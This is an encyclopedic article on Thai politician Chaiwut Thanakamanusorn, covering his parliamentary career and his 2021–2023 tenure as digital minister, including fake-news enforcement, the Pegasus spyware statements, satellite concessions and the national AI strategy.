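# Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn: political career and tenure as Thailand's Minister of Digital Economy and Society

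## Education, early career and years in parliament, 1971 to March 2021

Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn (born 2 November 1971) is a Thai politician from Sing Buri, a small province 130 kilometres north of Bangkok. He was Minister of Digital Economy and Society under Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha from March 2021 to September 2023. Since December 2025 he has led the Rak Chart Party, which he founded. Before joining the cabinet, he represented three parties in the House of Representatives, held a Senate seat for less than two months, and spent five years under a court-ordered ban from politics.

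### Parliament, the 2014 coup and Palang Pracharath

Thailand's parliament consists of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Some House members are elected by individual constituencies, where they need a local following. Others enter from national party lists, if their party has placed them high enough. Chaiwut has been both a constituency and a party-list MP. The number of House seats of each kind and the way senators are chosen changed with each new constitution, and his career has spanned those of 1997, 2007 and 2017.

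On 22 May 2014 the army, under its commander General Prayut Chan-o-cha, seized power after months of street protests against the elected government. Prayut became prime minister and led a junta for the next five years. Palang Pracharath, a party linked to that junta, was formed in 2018 to contest the March 2019 election. It finished second in seats to Pheu Thai, the party the army had removed from office, but formed a coalition. In June 2019 a joint sitting of both chambers chose Prayut as prime minister by 500 votes to 244. The junta had picked the 250 senators, and 249 of them voted for him. Palang Pracharath was the core of the new government, and Chaiwut was one of the party's MPs.

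### Education and work outside politics

Chaiwut attended Triam Udom Suksa School, a selective state school in Bangkok, then earned a bachelor's degree in engineering at Chulalongkorn University and a master's in engineering at the University of Southern California. *Chaiwut DES minister* (2021), a profile published as he took office by Thai PBS World, the English-language service of Thailand's public broadcaster, lists only these two degrees. Some other profiles add a master's in economics from Chulalongkorn.

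Outside politics, Chaiwut worked at Kasikorn Bank, lectured in business administration at Rangsit University, a private university near Bangkok, and was an engineer at Gulf JP, an electricity producer. He was also director of community relations at Gulf Energy Development, a related company.

The profiles differ on when he did this work. Thai PBS World places the Gulf Energy Development post and the Rangsit lecturing in the years of his political ban, after 2008. Thairath's *Biography of Rakchat Party Prime Minister Candidates* (2025), a newspaper profile from his later campaign, says he lectured and worked as an engineer before he "fully" entered politics. It also credits him with positions on budget committees and in energy agencies, which it does not name. The later date must be right for the community relations post, because Gulf Energy Development did not exist until 2011, ten years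 after his first election. The Thairath profile also gets other dates wrong, putting the start of his term as minister in 2019 instead of 2021 and the start of his party leadership in 2021 instead of 2025. The lecturing and the Gulf JP job are harder to date, and he may have done some of that work both before and after his first period in parliament. The bank job is also undated. If it came before politics, he held it in his twenties, since he was 29 when he first won a seat.

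### From the Democrats to Chart Thai, 2001 to 2007

He won that seat in Sing Buri at the general election of January 2001, standing for the Democrat Party, Thailand's oldest. Thai PBS World and Thairath both report his Democrat candidacy, though some summaries of his career omit it and begin with his next party. The Democrats had led the outgoing government but lost the election to Thai Rak Thai, the new party of the businessman Thaksin Shinawatra, which took 248 of the 500 seats. Chaiwut therefore began his parliamentary career in opposition.

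Three years later he left the Democrats for Chart Thai, a conservative party that was then a junior partner in Thaksin's coalition. Under the 1997 constitution, an MP who resigned from a party also lost the seat, so a move in 2004 would have ended his term months early but left him free to stand for Chart Thai at the election due in early 2005.

He appears to have been out of the House from the February 2005 election. The profiles by Thai PBS World and Thairath both go straight from his win in 2001 to his re-election in 2007, and neither records whether he stood in 2005. IDE-JETRO, a Japanese research institute that followed the election, counted his new party, Chart Thai, among only four parties with more than 100 candidates. But Thai Rak Thai won about three-quarters of the House, and many candidates with good local connections lost to it.

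The House elected in 2005 lasted only a year before Thaksin dissolved it. Chart Thai and the other main opposition parties boycotted the April 2006 election, the Constitutional Court annulled the result, and the army overthrew the government in September. Chaiwut won a seat in the House as a Chart Thai candidate at the next election, held in December 2007 under a new constitution.

He had now won under two party names, which may not be unusual in Sing Buri. Rathachatranon and Akahat (2015), in *The Research Project for Data Processing on the Local Politicians in Singburi*, studied the province's elected MPs and senators up to 2014 through interviews, observation and documents. They found that party labels mattered little in this small province where people know one another. Voters considered the candidate's own standing and regular work in the area, and candidates relied on relatives, business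 people and local politicians to bring in support. They also found that no party had won there more than twice in a row.

In the same study, Rathachatranon and Akahat concluded that no political family or group could control the vote. This is hard to reconcile with a common description of Chaiwut's background. According to Thai PBS World, his family has dominated Sing Buri politics for decades and owns gold shops and a cable television service in the province. The study's claim is better documented, although its interviewees were politicians and people close to them, who may have reasons to play down a rival's hold. It also fits the apparent gap in Chaiwut's own record after 2005. The family's position looks stronger in later years, which the study does not cover. Chaiwut's younger brother Chotiwut held Sing Buri for Palang Pracharath after 2019. In 2026 he won its single constituency for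 a different party, Bhumjaithai, with 57.1 per cent of the vote, according to the results in Thai PBS's *Sing Buri*. The family therefore has a base of support, which seems to follow it when it changes party.

### The dissolution of Chart Thai and the five-year ban

Chaiwut's second spell in the House lasted less than a year. Chart Thai had joined the coalition led by the People's Power Party, the successor to Thai Rak Thai. On 2 December 2008, the Constitutional Court dissolved both parties and a third coalition party for fraud in the 2007 election.

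The case was against the parties, but the 2007 constitution also penalised individuals. If a candidate broke the election law, and the party's leader or a member of its executive committee had taken part, or had known and failed to stop it, the law treated the offence as the party's own. The court could then dissolve the party. If it did, the leader and every member of the executive committee lost their electoral rights for five years, regardless of what each had personally done. In Chart Thai's case, the offender was himself a party executive, standing as a candidate in the nearby province of Chai Nat, which was enough for the rule to apply.

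The ban covered Chaiwut because he sat on the party's executive committee. The court did not need to find that he had bought votes or known of anyone who did, and Thai PBS World gives his position in the party as the only ground. He was one of 109 executives of the three parties who were banned that day. Defenders of the rule thought that only a shared penalty would make party leaders police their own candidates, while critics objected that it punished people for the acts of colleagues. The ruling was only an inconvenience for Chart Thai's ordinary MPs, who kept their seats and mostly moved to a successor party, Chartthaipattana. The executives could not follow them, and Chaiwut missed the 2011 general election.

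### The Senate seat of 2014 and the return to the House

The ban expired in December 2013, and Chaiwut returned to politics through the Senate. Under the 2007 constitution, each province elected one senator and a selection committee appointed the rest. Senators had to be independent of political parties, and former party members could stand only if they had left their party more than five years earlier. Chaiwut's party had ceased to exist on 2 December 2008, so he could just meet this condition at the Senate election on 30 March 2014.

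After a long wait to return to parliament, he won the Sing Buri seat, but he lost it soon afterwards when the military seized power in May and dissolved the Senate within two days. In 2018 he joined Palang Pracharath, the party linked to the same junta, and became a member of its executive board. Holding a similar position in 2008 had kept him out of politics for five years.

At the March 2019 election he stood on Palang Pracharath's national list, while his brother won the Sing Buri constituency. Voters that year had a single ballot, which counted both for the local candidate and towards the party's national total. Election officials used that total to work out how many of the 500 seats each party was due, subtracted the constituencies it had won, and filled the difference from its list. Chaiwut's seat therefore depended on the party's national vote and his rank within the party, and no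 longer directly on the voters of Sing Buri.

### Defending the government, 2019 to 2021

Thai PBS World reported that Chaiwut was one of the "sharp-tongued" coalition MPs in the new House whose task was to defend government leaders during sittings. This work matters most in no-confidence debates, when the opposition accuses named ministers and the House then votes on whether each keeps office. Prayut's government faced two in this period, in February 2020 and February 2021. But Chaiwut's best-known remarks were about the student-led protests that filled Bangkok's streets from mid-2020.

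The protesters began in July by demanding the dissolution of parliament, a new constitution and an end to the harassment of critics. On 10 August students at a rally at Thammasat University read out ten demands for reform of the monarchy, a subject that Thai politicians had seldom discussed in public. The demands included repealing the law against insulting the king, separating the king's personal property from the crown's, and stopping the palace from endorsing coups. By the autumn the movement's main demands were Prayut's resignation, a new constitution and reform of the monarchy.

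Chaiwut responded that the call for Prayut to go was a cover. He said the protesters' real target was "the dog owner, not the dog", using their own image of the prime minister as the dog. He saw no need to reform the monarchy, saying, "The institution is good already. Just leave them alone." He said its power came from people's love for it and faith in it. He also claimed that unnamed politicians were brainwashing the students and using them as tools, and in December 2020 he said these politicians' goal went beyond bringing down the government.

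These accusations were serious, because saying that a protester's real target was the monarchy came close to alleging a crime. Under Section 112 of the criminal code, insulting the king carries three to fifteen years in prison for each offence, and in November 2020 the authorities had begun to use the law again after a pause of more than two years.

In their August statement, the students described their ten points as a good-faith proposal to help the monarchy keep the people's respect within a democracy, and they denied that they meant to overthrow it. Chaiwut was right that many of them wanted to change the monarchy as well as the government, but they had been saying so openly for months when he spoke in December. He also suggested that reform was a step towards something worse, which contradicted their stated position. Thai PBS World reported no evidence from him for this suggestion or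 for the charge of brainwashing. Other establishment politicians were accusing the opposition of plotting against the monarchy at the time, which Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit and his allies vehemently denied. Thanathorn had stood against Prayut in the 2019 vote for prime minister, and the Constitutional Court had dissolved his Future Forward Party in February 2020.

Chaiwut was still making this case as a party-list MP when three cabinet posts fell vacant in February 2021. He became digital minister the following month.

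## Appointment as minister and the control of online speech, 2021 to 2022

On 24 February 2021 the Criminal Court in Bangkok convicted three serving ministers for their part in the street protests of 2013 and 2014, which had ended in Prayut's coup. One of them was Buddhipongse Punnakanta (also spelled Puttipong), who had run the digital ministry since July 2019. The court sentenced him to seven years in prison. All three had to leave office immediately, even if they appealed, as Khaosod English reported in *Cabinet Reshuffle Replaces 3 Members Booted by Court* (2021).

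Prayut and his party disagreed about who should replace them. According to a source in Sattaburuth's (2021) *Prayut, Prawit disagree over candidates for cabinet reshuffle*, the prime minister wanted outside experts, while Prawit Wongsuwan, the deputy prime minister who led Palang Pracharath, wanted party members. Ninety of the party's MPs signed a petition supporting Prawit. Thammanat Prompao, a deputy agriculture minister whose faction had more than 40 MPs, was seeking the digital post, as he had in 2019, according to a source in Thai PBS World's *Cabinet shake-up brings headache for PM Prayut, opportunity for Thamanat*.

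Earlier speculation had placed Chaiwut at the education ministry. When a Palang Pracharath source named him for the digital post on 11 March, the news surprised several party members, the Bangkok Post reported in *New names in cabinet lotto* (2021). By then Prawit had sent the party's names to the prime minister. The same source attributed the new education minister's promotion to her family's ties with Prayut and Prawit, but offered no such explanation for Chaiwut's. This account rests on anonymous party sources, but the outcome is consistent with it, since Palang Pracharath MPs took both of the party's vacant posts and Thammanat kept his position.

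The Royal Gazette published the appointment on 23 March, and Chaiwut took his oath before the king on 27 March. He had two engineering degrees, but this was his first cabinet post. In *Chaiwut vows to thwart fake news*, the Bangkok Post asked him about the specialist knowledge the job might need. He replied that the ministry had agencies and specialists for its projects and that his role was to make proper decisions. He was more concerned about "political wrangling that could happen between organisations".

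He declined to rank his other tasks until his first working day, but told the newspaper that "any content deemed to violate related laws must be strictly tackled through legal action." Thai PBS World reported that he told other reporters that week that suppressing websites that insulted the monarchy was "still a big job that needs doing", and complained of past delays in acting against accounts with fake users. As an MP he had defended the monarchy against the student protesters, and the ministry he now led could go to court over their posts.

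### The Anti-Fake News Centre and the blocking of websites

Chaiwut said he would act through the Anti-Fake News Centre, which Buddhipongse had set up in 2019. Its original design had four sub-committees, which Thai News Agency's *Anti-Fake News Center to Open in Nov* lists as covering natural disasters, the economy, health products and cosmetics, and a broad fourth category of government policy, government news, social order and national security.

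The Centre finds suspect posts through public complaints or its own monitoring. In *Thailand*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 described this monitoring as a mix of artificial intelligence and human analysts who watch Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and other platforms. Staff then ask the government body responsible for the subject whether the claim is true, so a rumour about vaccines goes to the health authorities. If that body says the claim is not true, the Centre publishes it with a label such as "fake" or "distorted". In one week of February 2022 the Centre identified 107 false reports, 34 of them about Covid-19, according to Asia News Network's *Fake news about govt vaccine programme is causing panic, says Thai ministry* (2022).

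This procedure works well for false cures and forged announcements, because the responsible agency usually knows the facts. It works badly for criticism of the government, because the agency checking a claim may be the one being criticized.

The Centre's label does not take a page down. To block one, an official prepares a petition under the Computer Crime Act, the minister approves it, and a judge decides. The grounds include false information that harms the public, threats to national security and insults to the monarchy. The Act also covers material that breaks no law but offends public order or good morals, though a screening committee appointed by the minister must agree before such a petition goes to court. If the judge grants the order, the ministry sends it to internet providers and platforms. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 200,000 baht (about US$6,000 at the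 time) and another 5,000 baht for each day of delay.

The minister can decide which blocking requests reach a judge, and he issues detailed regulations under the Act, but he cannot order a block himself. Criminal cases go through the police and the courts, so he cannot convict anyone either.

In May 2021, during what was then Thailand's worst Covid-19 outbreak, the government expanded this system. On 14 May Prawit told the Centre to intensify its work, especially on claims about vaccines and the spread of the disease. Four days later Prayut created a committee on false information on social media. On 27 May Chaiwut set up three sub-committees, one to supervise social media, one to strengthen law enforcement, and one to draft new regulations under the Computer Crime Act. He also suggested that users might have to register their accounts with their real names and identity details, and that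 platforms might have to open offices in Thailand. In June Prayut asked the Council of State, the government's legal advisers, to review foreign laws on social media, and told officials to look at India's in particular.

ARTICLE 19 objected that compulsory registration would end anonymity online and that local offices would expose a platform's staff to pressure from the authorities. The second concern was practical in mid-2021 because the ministry was already in a dispute with Facebook that it had few means of winning.

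### The dispute with Facebook

On 2 June 2021 a court ordered Facebook and Thai internet providers to block eight accounts. They included those of Pavin Chachavalpongpun, a political commentator in exile; his discussion group, Royalist Marketplace; and the journalist Andrew MacGregor Marshall. Thai PBS World reported that the owners of all eight ran them from abroad, out of reach of the Thai police.

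Later that month Chaiwut said that Facebook had refused to comply. "I will bring legal action against Facebook in Thailand and its headquarters," he said. He asked the company to respect Thai rules because it had so many users in the country. Thailand had about 50 million Facebook accounts.

Those numbers gave Facebook a reason to stay on good terms with the government, but they also made it hard to punish. Because Facebook encrypts its traffic, a Thai internet provider could not block a single page without blocking the entire site. Only Facebook could carry out the order, and the fines in the Act were trivial for a business of its size. Facebook had given way once before, in August 2020, when it blocked an earlier version of Pavin's group after a court order. The block applied only to users inside Thailand, and a replacement group soon took its place.

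The ministry had more success with other material. In late June Chaiwut said that the courts had ruled against 164 web addresses that month. The Bangkok Post reported that the courts had ordered the closure of 54 addresses, of which 19 went offline on 2 June. These figures cover only a few weeks, but they suggest that the ministry had little trouble getting court orders and more trouble getting companies to carry them out.

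Officials also used the term "fake news" loosely in this case. Chaiwut discussed the eight accounts at a meeting on suppressing false information, and the court order cited fake news as its ground. But the accounts were known for criticising the monarchy, and their owners were accused of insulting it, an offence under Section 112 that does not require a statement to be false.

### Covid-19 and criticism of the government

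The pandemic gave the ministry a stronger argument for acting against false information, since a false claim about a vaccine could lead to deaths. It also made the government's performance the main subject of public debate. By early September 2021 Thailand had fully vaccinated only about 13 per cent of its people, compared with a world average of about 28 per cent.

Chaiwut warned people to "think twice before posting fake or distorted news on the internet", The Thaiger reported in *Social media users can face legal action for spreading false Covid-19 information*. Under the Computer Crime Act, false posts that could cause unrest or threaten national security carried up to five years in prison and a fine of 100,000 baht. The Emergency Decree, which gave the government special powers during the pandemic, allowed another two years in prison and a further fine of 40,000 baht.

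Few people received such penalties, at least by the one official count Chaiwut gave. He said the authorities had prosecuted 18 people for posts about Covid-19 and the vaccine programme, according to The Nation's *Six slapped with fines, jail time for COVID fake news*. Six went to prison or paid fines, and the other 12 received a warning after they deleted their posts and promised not to offend again. Eighteen is a very small number for a country with tens of millions of social media users, and the ministry may have relied more on fear of prosecution than on prosecution itself. The figure also leaves out people who deleted a post, or never wrote one, because of the warnings.

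A complainant named Sonthiya listed more than 20 influencers and said that their criticism of the government was "baseless disinformation" that broke three laws. According to the Bangkok Post's *Police to rein in influencers*, singers and television stars had said, for example, that the vaccination plan was unclear and that the government had mismanaged a struggling health system. These are opinions about policy, which a fact-checker could not label true or false. Chaiwut, who did not bring the complaint, responded to the controversy by reminding internet users that sharing fake news about the government was illegal.

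Prayut issued the most far-reaching measure, Regulation 29, under his emergency powers at the end of July 2021. It let officials order internet providers, without a court order, to cut off people who spread news that could cause fear, and it put at risk the licences of providers that refused. Access Now (2021), an international digital rights group, objected in a joint statement with other organisations, citing an analysis by the Thai legal group iLaw, which found that the decree gave the government no general power to suspend internet services. That power existed only in a "severe" state of emergency, which the government had not declared. Thai media organisations challenged the regulation in the Civil Court, which suspended it on 6 August, and the government withdrew it within days.

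Despite complaints from Thai media organisations about a crackdown on free expression, Chaiwut also announced a working group to combat misinformation through "administrative, tax and social measures", The Nation reported in *Govt intensifies ‘fake news’ crackdown despite outcry from media, netizens*.

Human Rights Watch's Thai researcher, Sunai Phasuk, called the Anti-Fake News Centre "yet another censorship tool" and compared it to the junta's methods. Other rights advocates feared that officials would use it to monitor discussion of the monarchy. The ministry replied that false reports about the pandemic caused panic and that it was enforcing existing laws. This defence has some force for website blocking, because a judge had to approve each order. It is weaker for the Centre's labels and the minister's warnings, which could discourage lawful criticism that no court had reviewed. ARTICLE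 19's Matthew Bugher agreed that officials were right to be concerned about misinformation, but argued that censorship and criminal penalties would deepen the mistrust that helps it spread.

### The no-confidence vote of September 2021

The opposition took up the same complaint in parliament. In August 2021 it filed a no-confidence motion against Prayut and five ministers, including Chaiwut, who had been in office for less than five months. Most of the debate concerned the slow vaccine programme, the failure to contain Covid-19 and the handling of economic aid during the pandemic.

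On 3 September, Pakornwut Udompipatskul of the Move Forward Party, the successor to Future Forward, argued that the Anti-Fake News Centre, run by Chaiwut's ministry, was partisan. He said it cracked down on false claims that hurt the government but ignored misleading claims that made government policies look good, according to Fulcrum's *Digital repression deliberated*. The charge was plausible because the Centre relied on government agencies to check facts, and an agency has little reason to report a rumour that flatters it. Pakornwut made the case again in the debate on the 2024 budget, when he asked the House to cut the Centre's funding of 69.57 million baht.

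Chaiwut survived the House vote on 4 September by 267 votes to 202, with nine abstentions, according to the Bangkok Post. Prayut won by 264 to 208 after a plot to remove him had collapsed. Prayut blamed Thammanat for the plot and dismissed him from the cabinet days later. Palang Pracharath expelled Thammanat in January 2022, and he became leader of his own small party.

### The spyware statement of July 2022

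In June 2022 the opposition filed another motion, this time against Prayut and ten ministers. It accused Chaiwut of immoral behaviour and serious breaches of ethical standards. Chalermpalanupap (2022), in *Thai PM Needs to Show His Cards*, expected all the ministers to survive but thought Chaiwut and the labour minister, Suchart Chomklin, were most at risk. Both had received relatively few votes in 2021, and both had quarrelled with Thammanat, whose party now had 16 MPs. In May Chaiwut had said he could win without them. Thammanat replied that he had more than 40 MPs on his side.

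The day before the debate opened, three research groups published evidence that someone had hacked the phones of government critics. The groups were iLaw, Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and Digital Reach, which monitors digital rights in Southeast Asia. They had begun investigating in November 2021, after Apple warned some Thai iPhone owners that "state-sponsored attackers" might be targeting them. Citizen Lab's *GeckoSpy* (2022) found traces of Pegasus on the phones of at least 30 people, with infections between October 2020 and November 2021. Pegasus is a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to a phone's messages and calls. The targets included protest leaders, academics, a rapper and an actress. NSO says it sells only to government agencies.

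The forensic evidence that the hacking had taken place was strong, but the evidence of who was behind it was weaker. The researchers thought a link to the Thai government was likely but, as NSO pointed out, they also said that the traces on the phones did not identify a particular customer. The Thai police denied using the program, and the digital ministry had earlier denied any knowledge of the matter.

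On the evening of 19 July, the first day of the debate, opposition MPs asked Chaiwut about the findings. He told the House that he knew of systems that could listen in on a mobile phone, view its screen and read its messages. As far as he knew, they were for national security and drug cases, such as finding out where a dealer would make a drop. The Bangkok Post's *Govt admits using phone spyware, cites ‘national security’* quoted him in translation as saying, "There was usage of this sort but it is very limited." He added that his own ministry had studied such software but did not use it because it had no authority to do so. BenarNews, in *Minister*, quoted him as saying that other agencies did have it.

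Some reports went further than he had. Coconuts, in *Thai gov't admits to using Pegasus spyware*, wrote that he had admitted to the use of Pegasus, and the Manushya Foundation, a Thai rights group, inserted "Pegasus" in brackets when quoting him in its response, *#DigitalRights*. The Bangkok Post noted that he had not named the program, the agency or any target. The inference was natural because he had been answering questions about Pegasus, but he acknowledged a practice, not the hacking of these 30 people.

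On 21 July, Picharn Chaowapatanawong of Move Forward named five more people whose phones had been attacked. Three were from his own party and two from the Progressive Movement, which former leaders of Future Forward had founded. Most of the attacks coincided with outspoken speeches in parliament, according to Prachatai, a Thai news site. Picharn had also searched police spending reports for evidence of what surveillance equipment the authorities had bought.

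The next day, three days after his original remarks to the House about phone spyware, Chaiwut withdrew the most damaging part of them. He told the House that he had been speaking about such systems in general: "I did not say that it existed in the Thai government." The Bangkok Post's *Chaiwut walks back spyware comments* (2022) called this an about-face, and it is hard to read it otherwise. His first remark, that he knew such systems existed, could have been about any country. But he had also said that their use was limited to special cases, and had contrasted his own ministry's lack of authority with the powers of other agencies. Those comments make sense only as a description of Thailand. He may only have been repeating what he had heard, which would explain why he gave no details.

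According to Citizen Lab's report, Chaiwut had suggested earlier, in February 2022, that Thailand still needed a single internet gateway, one channel for all traffic to and from other countries, to protect national security. The junta had proposed this in 2015 but dropped it after a public outcry over how much easier it would make blocking foreign websites.

### The no-confidence vote of July 2022

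Chaiwut had to defend himself over cybercrime as well as spyware. Saran Timsuwan, a Pheu Thai MP, said that Chaiwut had used his powers to protect the government while online fraud, data theft and illegal gambling spread. Chaiwut replied that every country had these problems, and that the gangs behind fraudulent calls were hard to arrest because they worked from neighbouring countries, as The Nation reported in *No laxity in tackling cybercrimes, minister tells lawmakers* (2022).

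The vote took place on 23 July, after intense lobbying of the small parties. Chaiwut survived by 249 votes to 205, with 18 abstentions, according to the Thai Parliament's official record, *The 14th session of the 25th House of Representatives meeting* (2022). He received 18 fewer votes of confidence than in September 2021. Of the five politicians who faced both votes, only Suchart lost more, with 20 fewer, while Prayut lost eight. Chalermpalanupap had predicted low votes for Chaiwut and Suchart if Thammanat's party withheld its support. Their results fit that explanation better than a revolt over spyware, for which Suchart was not responsible.

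Chaiwut was never close to losing office. The opposition needed 239 votes, half of the House's membership, to remove a minister, and it fell 34 short. Abstentions by coalition MPs did not count toward the 239.

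## Data protection, online fraud, telecoms and AI policy, 2021 to 2023

Besides controlling online speech, Chaiwut's ministry oversaw the state telecoms company, held the contract for the country's satellites and was responsible for the new data protection law. In March 2021, he promised the Bangkok Post that he would act against fake news. Business leaders also told the newspaper what they wanted from him, and most of their requests were unrelated to online content.

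Vichai Bencharongkul, who chaired the Thai Chamber of Commerce's committee on the digital economy, wanted the state firms TOT and CAT Telecom to merge smoothly into National Telecom. He also asked for a relief plan for small businesses that were not ready for the Personal Data Protection Act, then due to take full effect in June. Pichit Viwatrujirapong, president of the Association of Thai ICT Industry, sought support for research skills in artificial intelligence (AI), big data and health technology. The ministry also faced a deadline in September, when a private company's contract to run the Thaicom satellites would end.

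### National Telecom and the Thaicom satellites

The merger that created National Telecom formally took place in January 2021, two months before Chaiwut's appointment, so he inherited a new company and had to make it work. Vichai wanted the company to continue its predecessors' projects, which included 5G, a government data centre and moving overhead cables underground. The data centre project continued, and at the end of 2022 the government chose the project's cloud service to host a national AI platform.

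In 1991 the government gave a 30-year satellite concession to Shin Corporation, the company of future prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, which set up Thaicom to run the service. Thaicom built the satellites, transferred them to the state, and operated them in return for a share of the revenue. By 2021 Thaicom had paid the state 13.85 billion baht, almost ten times the minimum in the contract, according to The Nation's *DES to ensure smooth transition of satellite operations from Thaicom to NT* (2021).

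Two of the satellites would outlast the concession. Thaicom 4 provided broadband and was designed to last until 2023, while Thaicom 6 carried television and could run until 2029. The ministry had the right to keep operating both, but National Telecom needed a partner to run them. In the Bangkok Post's *Fair auction to determine fate of Thaicom satellites*, Chaiwut said an auction would settle the matter. "The bidding will be transparent and we are confident in selecting qualified players," he said, though the ministry had not yet set the conditions.

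He also raised an old dispute over Thaicom's ownership. The 1991 contract required Shin, later renamed InTouch, to hold at least 51 per cent of the company. In 2003, when Thaksin was prime minister, Thaicom asked the ministry to lower the minimum to 40 per cent, and the government agreed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later ruled against that approval, but InTouch never restored its stake, which stood at 41 per cent in 2021. Singtel of Singapore was InTouch's largest shareholder, with 21 per cent. Chaiwut said InTouch should hold the 51 per cent the contract required and that foreigners should not own more of Thaicom than Thais did.

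On 19 April 2021, Gulf Energy Development announced plans to take over InTouch. Chaiwut had once been Gulf's director of community relations, and a Thai buyer would have eased the problem he had just described. He told the Bangkok Post that he did not know what would follow from the offer or whether it would raise the Thai share. The newspaper reported nothing to suggest that he had known of the bid in advance. The rule he cited was 30 years old. Gulf became InTouch's largest shareholder later that year.

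The handover went smoothly. Thaicom began transferring the satellite assets on 30 July, and the concession ended on 10 September. Chaiwut visited the company's headquarters the day before it ended and said television and telecoms services would continue as normal. He said state control would strengthen the country's telecoms and help reserve the orbital positions that international rules allot to its satellites.

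By then, however, the plan for an operator had changed, and a national committee on the digital economy had assigned the satellites to National Telecom for the transition. According to the Bangkok Post's *NT looks to hire Thaicom to handle satellite systems*, the state company was considering paying Thaicom to handle the control systems. Hiring Thaicom was practical because it had 30 years of experience, but it would leave the state dependent on the company it was replacing.

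The ministry was also in arbitration with Thaicom over two claims. It argued that the newer satellites Thaicom 7 and 8 fell under the concession, so the company owed the state a share of their revenue. Thaicom replied that it operated them under a licence from the telecoms regulator, to which it already paid a fee. The ministry also wanted the company to replace Thaicom 5, which it had taken out of orbit in February 2020, or pay about 7 billion baht in compensation. Thaicom said it had told the ministry in advance how long the satellite would last and had consulted officials before removing it. On 9 September, the day before the handover, Prayut appointed a 16-member panel to check whether Thaicom and InTouch had kept to the contract.

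Thailand was replacing concessions with licences for future satellites, and the regulator planned to auction the licences in four packages of orbital slots on 24 July 2021. The Bangkok Post's *NBTC urged to delay upcoming auction* reported that Chaiwut asked for a delay until the regulator had a new board. The regulator moved the auction to 28 August, then cancelled it because only a Thaicom subsidiary had agreed to take part.

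A sale with one bidder would have replaced Thaicom's concession with something close to a private monopoly. Before the next attempt, the ministry asked the regulator to reserve some satellite capacity for public use, and Chaiwut said National Telecom had been told to bid. According to the Bangkok Post's *DES asks for capacity from satellite auction*, National Telecom might have to seek a deal with a winner if it failed to win the slots it wanted. The auction took place in January 2023. National Telecom won one package and a Thaicom subsidiary won two, so Thaicom remained the stronger company.

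### Personal data and the threat of March 2023

Parliament had passed the Personal Data Protection Act in 2019. It requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for collecting or using personal data, and to keep the data secure. People can ask to see what an organisation holds about them. These duties apply to a small shop with a customer list as well as to a bank, which is why Vichai wanted help for small firms. The government postponed full enforcement until 2022, which gave businesses more time to prepare during the pandemic but left the public without the law's full protection for longer.

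The best-known data case of Chaiwut's tenure came in March 2023. A hacker using the name 9Near claimed on a website to have the personal data of 55 million Thais, more than four-fifths of the population, and threatened to release it. Several journalists received text messages containing their own details.

Khaosod English reported on 1 April that the government had blocked the website. Chaiwut threatened to hunt down the people responsible. Blocking the site limited the publicity but could not recover any data, and whoever held the files could still post them elsewhere. In April police identified an army sergeant as their suspect, and he surrendered.

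The hacker claimed to have the data of 55 million people, and some summaries of Chaiwut's career say that the data of that many people "were leaked" to hackers. The text messages are good evidence that the hacker had some genuine records, and therefore that some organisation had failed to protect them, but they covered only a handful of people. A hacker trying to frighten the public or attract a buyer had an obvious reason to exaggerate the total.

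### Online fraud and the technology crime decree

The fraud gangs that Chaiwut had complained about in the House worked from abroad but needed Thai bank accounts to receive their victims' money. They often used "mule" accounts, which the owners had sold or lent. In March 2023 the government issued an emergency decree on technology crime aimed at these accounts. An emergency decree takes effect before parliament votes on it.

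The decree dealt mainly with how quickly banks could freeze stolen money. A gang can move money through several accounts within minutes, but a victim previously had to file a police report before a bank would act. Under the decree, the victim can call the bank first. The bank suspends the transaction and alerts the next bank in the chain, which does the same. The victim then has 72 hours to complain to the police, who have seven days to decide whether the freeze should continue. A bank that notices a suspicious transfer can also suspend it for up to seven days without waiting for a complaint, and banks may share information about suspect accounts.

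The decree also made it a crime to let someone else use one's account for fraud, punishable by up to three years in prison. People who recruit account holders face up to five years.

These powers were better suited to the problem than chasing suspects abroad, but they depended on the victim noticing the fraud quickly, because the accounts would probably be empty by the next day. They also let banks hold an innocent customer's money before a court had considered the case, which is presumably why the decree set short time limits.

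### The national AI strategy

Pichit's request for support in AI led to the most ambitious plan of the period, the *National AI Action Plan for the Development of Thailand* (2022), which Chaiwut's ministry submitted jointly with the Ministry of Higher Education, Science, Research and Innovation. Officials had revised the plan by January 2022 after comments from the state planning agency. The digital ministry's five-year plan, dated March 2022, still listed an earlier version that was meant to start in 2021, so the strategy seems to have slipped by a year.

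Part of the motive for the strategy was Thailand's position in an index of how ready governments are to use AI, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. *Thailand’s AI strategy to boost economic and social wellbeing*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes watching this index as a "decisive moment" in the strategy's origins. Thailand ranked 60th in 2020, which the action plan attributed partly to the lack of a concrete national AI policy at a time when 27 countries outside the European Union's joint effort had already published strategies.

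The plan also identified problems within Thailand, which had too few engineers and data scientists, relied on imported technology, and used AI mainly in large companies and a few start-ups. The ministries proposed work in five areas: ethics and regulation, computing and data infrastructure, education, research, and the use of AI by government and business. Eight pilot projects would run in 2022 and 2023, followed by wider use from 2024 to 2027.

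The cabinet approved the plan on 26 July 2022, three days after Chaiwut survived his second no-confidence vote. RYT9's *Cabinet Meeting Synopsis* (2022) records the decision alongside a tax cut for electric vehicles. The officials who explained the plan to ministers came from the National Electronics and Computer Technology Center (NECTEC), a state research institute under the higher education ministry. NECTEC's *The Cabinet approved the (Draft) Thailand National AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists nine targets for 2027:

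| Area | Target |
|---|---|
| Public awareness | At least 600,000 people aware of AI law and ethics |
| Law | An AI law or regulation in force |
| International ranking | A place in the top 50 for government AI readiness |
| Infrastructure | Digital investment for AI up by 10 per cent a year |
| Workforce | More than 30,000 people with AI skills |
| Research | At least 100 prototypes |
| Business and social benefit | At least 48 billion baht |
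| Adoption | At least 600 agencies and businesses using AI |
| Competitiveness | A gain of at least 60 billion baht from AI applications |

Thailand reached one of these targets almost immediately. Its rank rose from 59th in 2021 to 31st in 2022, according to figures published by ASEAN (2024). The new programmes can hardly explain the rise, because the national committee that was to carry out the plan did not meet until December 2022. If the lack of a strategy had lowered the country's score, as the ministries believed, adopting one would have raised it before anyone had been trained or any system built. The targets for skills and adoption are better tests of the plan, but they are harder to check. For example, "aware of AI law and ethics" could mean that someone had completed a course or had only seen an advertisement.

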